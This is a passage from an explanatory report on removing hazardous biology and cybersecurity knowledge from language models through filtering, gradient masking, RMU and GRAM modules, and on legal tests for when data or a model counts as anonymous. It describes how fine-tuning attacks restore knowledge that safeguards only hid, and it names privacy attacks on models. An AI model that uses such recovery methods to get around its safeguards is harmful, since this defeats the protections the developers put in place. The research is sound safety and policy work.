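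The rise from 33.3% to 81% is harder to explain because Moonshot had removed the security material from the later training. General skill probably accounts for much of it. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in unusual cases, and keep trying when an attempt fails. Ordinary programming and debugging teach all of this. Earlier training may also have taught K3 a good deal about software flaws, so that it lacked only the persistence to use this knowledge in a long task. The filter may also have missed some material. Moonshot's three scores cannot separate these explanations. Measuring how much general programming contributes alone would require a model filtered from the start of training.

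The scores also don't show how much fine-tuning on security material it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. They come from one company's test, and the gap might be larger or smaller on other tasks. An outside test did confirm that the released model is strong at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated computer networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The cuts may have kept Moonshot behind the best closed models, as it intended, but its release still raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download.

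### Facts that a model can work out

Kimi's result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the two projects filtered different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. In their experiments, models trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

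No amount of intelligence lets a model deduce a stranger's birthday, so removing every mention of the date from the training data keeps the model from learning it. A software flaw is different because all the evidence is in the code, and a good enough programmer can find it without having read about similar flaws. Hazardous biology probably lies between these cases. Many of its facts come only from experiments, but a model with a strong grasp of general biology and chemistry might still narrow down the possibilities. If so, a filter that works for a weak model could become less effective as models get better at research, even if it removes the same text.

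Language models have not yet shown this pattern in prediction tests. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The filtered models fell further behind on the removed subjects as size increased. The researchers suggest that small models get better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning ordinary English, which the filter leaves in, while larger models learn more of the virology itself. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured how well models predict the next piece of text. A model that predicts computer security papers poorly can still be able to find a flaw in a program.

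### Confining a subject to part of the network

A filter has to decide whether to keep or discard each document, and any hazardous document it misses becomes ordinary training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried a method that keeps the hazardous text but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. They call it *selective gradient masking*. Before training, the developer reserves some of the weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. If the subject is biology, training then treats each document according to its label:

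| Label | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active, and training changes them | Active, but training leaves them alone |
| Not biology | Switched off | Active, and training changes them |
| Uncertain | Active, and training changes them | Active, and training changes them |

The developer switches off the reserved weights when training on other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

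In the third row, the method improves on filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled document about biology mostly changes those weights too, because they respond to it most strongly. The researchers call this *absorption*. They measured it in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% as many. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

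For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Then they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles.

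| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A model treated with either of the last two methods needed two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, which is strong evidence that the knowledge had been removed. The model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth, which fits the earlier evidence that RMU mostly hides knowledge.

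Some of the masked model's advantage over the weak filter may reflect general damage, because the masked model was also slightly worse at other subjects. When the researchers allowed for this, the two models recovered at about the same rate later in fine-tuning. The method also slowed general learning by about 6%, which is expensive for a company that spends heavily on training. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, and biology was probably a larger share of the text than hazardous material would be. The researchers also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when an attacker puts the missing information in the prompt.

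### Modules for approved users

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, developed a related method with researchers at Anthropic. In *GRAM* (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the developer adds a separate small module to every layer for each hazardous subject. A layer's output is

*m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the large shared part, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose the second module is for virology and the third for cybersecurity. A vetted virology laboratory would get a model with *m*₂ = 1 and *m*₃ = 0, and the public would get one with both at 0.

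During training, a virology paper activates both the shared part and the virology module. It always changes the module, but changes the shared part only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Changing the shared part more often makes the complete model better at virology, but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the module is deleted.

That experiment used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a model that could be used with any of 16 combinations of subjects. Turning a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability.

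Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the scored model's performance. A score of 1 means the model matches the ordinary one, and lower scores on a removed subject mean better removal. When half the training text had no labels, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and GRAM scored 0.60. Filtering had barely worked because the models learned most of what the filter had taken out from the unlabelled half.

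When the data was fully labeled, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. In that method, the developer trains one model on filtered text, then trains a small set of added weights on each hazardous subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing or when a user needed several subjects at once.

The evidence that GRAM withstands fine-tuning is weaker than the evidence for the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The attack on GRAM used only about half a million tokens on each subject, roughly 1% of the training data on that subject and a six-hundredth of the tokens in the largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. Roland and colleagues say that a bigger attack should recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. They tested the two largest model sizes only once each, and do not know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an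 assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Documents that no label fits

Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The rest might have taught the model something useful. The 2% it missed may matter more, because if a hundred papers describe the same dangerous method and the classifier has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

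Nobody knows how much a model would learn from that one paper. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents containing hazardous facts, a developer who trains a larger model on more text will need a more accurate filter. But the malicious documents were designed to influence the model, and an ordinary paper may have less effect.

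Better classifiers would not fully solve this problem, because a single document can contain both hazardous and harmless material. An article about a vaccine may include a paragraph on how the virus spreads, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the article. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter reduced what the model learned about biology by discarding articles on medicine and chemistry too. Selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology and more of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, apparently because the reserved weights absorbed some of the biology in articles with other labels. A developer could also label paragraphs instead of documents, but would then have far more labels to check.

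A single sentence, such as the description of a software flaw, can be used for both good and harm. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. GRAM avoids part of this problem by letting a company decide who gets the ability instead of removing it for everyone. This works only while the company keeps the weights private. If it published the model with the modules only switched off, anyone could switch them back on, so it would have to delete them before publishing.

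Moonshot faced that choice without modules. According to AsiaOne, the company argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. An organisation that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro for this purpose gets the same reduced model as an attacker. It cannot apply for the full version, as a customer of a hosted service can, and still keep the work on its own computers.

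## The legal test for calling data or a model anonymous

Researchers have done most of the testing of claims that a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Claims about personal data also face a legal test, because privacy law often stops applying once data no longer identifies anyone. In *Explaining de-identification*, Rijo (2026) calls the point of de-identification "legal rather than technical". A hospital has a strong reason to call its records anonymous, because it may then be able to sell them or use them for new purposes without asking its patients.

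### Eighteen identifiers or an expert's finding

HIPAA, whose privacy rules the Weld case helped to shape, gives US health organisations two ways to de-identify records. The first, *Safe Harbor*, requires them to delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. They may keep only the year from birth and admission dates. They may keep at most the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

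If the invented clinic had followed these rules, Anna Berg's neighbour would have found two patients from postcode area 402 who were born in 1961. But the rules don't require removing length of stay. Berg spent five nights in hospital and the other patient none, so a neighbour who noticed that she was away that week could still have found her row.

The second route, *Expert Determination*, could catch this. Someone with statistical expertise must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. HIPAA gives no number for "very small", so two experts can reach different conclusions about the same file. The list is easier to apply and check, but like k-anonymity, it works only if somebody has already thought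 of the attributes that matter.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, has no such list. Data is anonymous if neither the data holder nor anyone else could identify the people it describes by "means reasonably likely to be used". Regulators must consider the money and time an attacker would need, and the technology available. The same data can therefore stop being anonymous, for example when language models make it cheap to match forum accounts to names.

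In 2014 EU regulators advised data holders to check whether anyone could single out a person, link that person's records or infer facts about them. Lestyán and colleagues report that later research found errors in this advice, in which the regulators wrongly claimed that k-anonymity prevents singling out. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), with public comment open until 30 October. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis's briefing *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), data holders should reassess anonymised datasets periodically because attacks improve. Reassessment is sensible for data they still control but comes too late for files they have already published.

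The draft also follows a 2025 ruling on who counts as the attacker. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle data, agreed, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

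The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about their authors.
- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot realistically find out whom it describes.
- The SRB's duty to inform people began when it collected their comments. What mattered for that duty was whether the SRB could identify them, not whether Deloitte could.

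The court sent the case back to a lower court. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains that the same dataset can now be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A claim that data is anonymous is therefore incomplete unless the data holder says for whom.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the proposal, data would not have been personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the people in it, even if a later recipient could. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission presented as a simplification of EU digital law.

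The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The objection is strongest for the part about later recipients, because the danger in the Netflix case came from recipients of the ratings who knew something that other recipients did not.

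The Council, which represents member states' governments, also opposed the change and agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the current definition. It also wants new wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). For now, the current definition and the court's reading of it remain in force.

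### When a model counts as anonymous

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". It also explains how a developer could show that a model is anonymous, so the better reading is that regulators must judge each model separately. Lestyán and colleagues instead take the quoted phrase to mean that such models are never anonymous.

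The EDPB does not accept that weights are harmless because they are only numbers. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in them, and it still counts if someone can get it out, even in an inaccurate form. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

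Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. A low average risk is therefore not enough. If a model trained on a million patients' records readily reveals 100 of them, the average risk is one in 10,000, but those 100 patients have no protection. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

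The EDPB lists attacks that a developer might test, among them attribute inference, membership inference and reconstruction. For a model trained on the clinic's table, the others could look like this:

| Attack | What the tester tries to do |
|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Get stored records out of the model |
| Regurgitation | See whether the model repeats rows of the table |
| Model inversion | Work back from the model's responses to the data behind them |

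The EDPB says that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Netflix's assurances failed because they lacked this caution. Retraining is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and regulators must consider attackers with direct access to the model. A regulator would therefore have good grounds to ask for a retraining test of an open-weight model. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

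The developer has to prove the claim. Ideally, its documents should include:

- the attackers it considered and the risks it found;
- what it did to limit personal data, for each source of training data;
- who tested the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results;
- the number of weights compared with the amount of training data, since a model with many weights for little data may memorise more;
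- what it told the model's users about the remaining risks.

If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the protection works, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator does not have to extract anyone's data first. Narayanan and Shmatikov had argued for this burden of proof after their work on Netflix.

The main weakness of the test is that the word "insignificant" is vague. Lestyán and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sénéchal's criticism that the EDPB set no threshold and did not distinguish between kinds of model. For example, the EDPB considers differential privacy important evidence but names no acceptable value of ε. Without a threshold, a developer and a regulator could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is anonymous.

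That disagreement can matter a lot when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. The EDPB considers that if the developer then makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, provided that running it involves no personal data. The developer could then keep using the model. Certified unlearning of one person's records would not be enough to make the model anonymous, because everyone else's data would still have influenced the weights.

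### Penalties for false claims

Under US consumer protection law, the test is instead whether a company misled people. In a 2022 warning quoted in Simmons-Marengo's *How We Can Save Anonymization*, the FTC called claims of anonymity "often deceptive" and said that untrue ones can break the law. It cited research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a dataset.

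The FTC has also warned companies about *hashing*, which turns data such as an email address into a string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so a company can still follow one person across datasets. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Avast, which makes antivirus software. Avast had told users that it would share their browsing data only in anonymous and aggregate form. According to the FTC, a subsidiary sold detailed browsing records with a unique identifier for each browser, much like the numbers AOL put on its users' searches. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising. Because Avast settled, no court ruled on whether its promise was deceptive.

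European regulators have punished similar failures under data protection law. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that was supposed to be anonymous but was not. The Italian regulator also sanctioned the national statistics institute for failing to prevent re-identification, and said that organisational measures and ethical codes were not enough by themselves.

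Lestyán and colleagues count such misstatements as anonymity-washing, but admit that it is often hard to prove that a company meant to deceive. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, and does not have to prove intent. The law can therefore be used against careless promises as well as dishonest ones, though usually only after the data has left the company.

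### How far the failures should drive policy

In 2010, Ohm argued from the Weld, AOL and Netflix cases that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but not both. He said lawmakers should stop exempting data from privacy law just because someone has deleted a list of identifiers. He wanted regulators to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, which depend partly on whether the data is public, how much of it there is and who might want to misuse it.

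El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) tested the evidence behind such arguments in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They found 14 published attacks, which had re-identified about 26% of records on average. But only two had targeted data that met existing de-identification standards. One of those two, the government test of HIPAA data that Barth-Jones describes, used health data and re-identified 0.013% of records.

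The review shows that the famous failures are poor evidence about well-protected health data. The review is much weaker evidence that the standards work, because that conclusion rests mainly on a single test. The 26% figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 48%. Researchers who want to demonstrate a danger tend to choose easy targets, which would produce the same pattern whether or not the standards worked.

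In *No Silver Bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied to defenders of de-identification that low estimates of risk depend on assuming unrealistic limits on what an attacker knows and tries. Cohen's later attack on the EdX records partly supports them, because Harvard and MIT had followed expert guidance in de-identifying the records, though defenders could fairly point out that the attack re-identified few people.

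The two sides partly measure different things. A hospital that shares records with researchers under contract can reasonably care about the average risk, and El Emam's review is a good reason to hold it to a recognised standard. Ohm has the better argument when anyone can download and keep a file, because the standard may be out of date long before the file disappears.

### No comparable test for hazardous knowledge

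All these rules protect the people whom data is about. A method for making a virus more transmissible isn't about any person, so a model could contain the whole method and still count as anonymous.

The EU AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, which include help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) lists six ways in which unlearning might help companies comply with the Act, from reducing bias to limiting harmful outputs. But the Act sets goals for a system's behaviour and remaining risk, and does not define when a model has lost a piece of knowledge. If a company uses unlearning to make a medical system more accurate, for instance, Marino and colleagues would judge the unlearning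 mainly by the system's accuracy and would not require proof that the faulty data had left no trace.

The closest thing to a test is in the code of practice that accompanies the Act, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign this voluntary code promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. A signatory that relied on RMU to make an open-weight model safe should therefore have to check whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company could also meet them by putting filters around a hosted model. Those filters may be adequate for safety, but the company could still wrongly tell the public that the model had forgotten the material.

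The FTC could in principle treat such a statement as deceptive, but it would have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. That could be hard, because the people most at risk from a biological weapon are not the ones choosing a chatbot.

Regulators could adapt much of Opinion 28/2024, including its burden of proof and its requirement for documented attacks. Specifying what a model must have forgotten would be harder. A patient's diagnosis is a definite fact that a tester can look for, whereas the ability to help build a weapon comes in degrees and may draw on thousands of facts. A regulator would need a list of those facts to test against and have to keep it secret.
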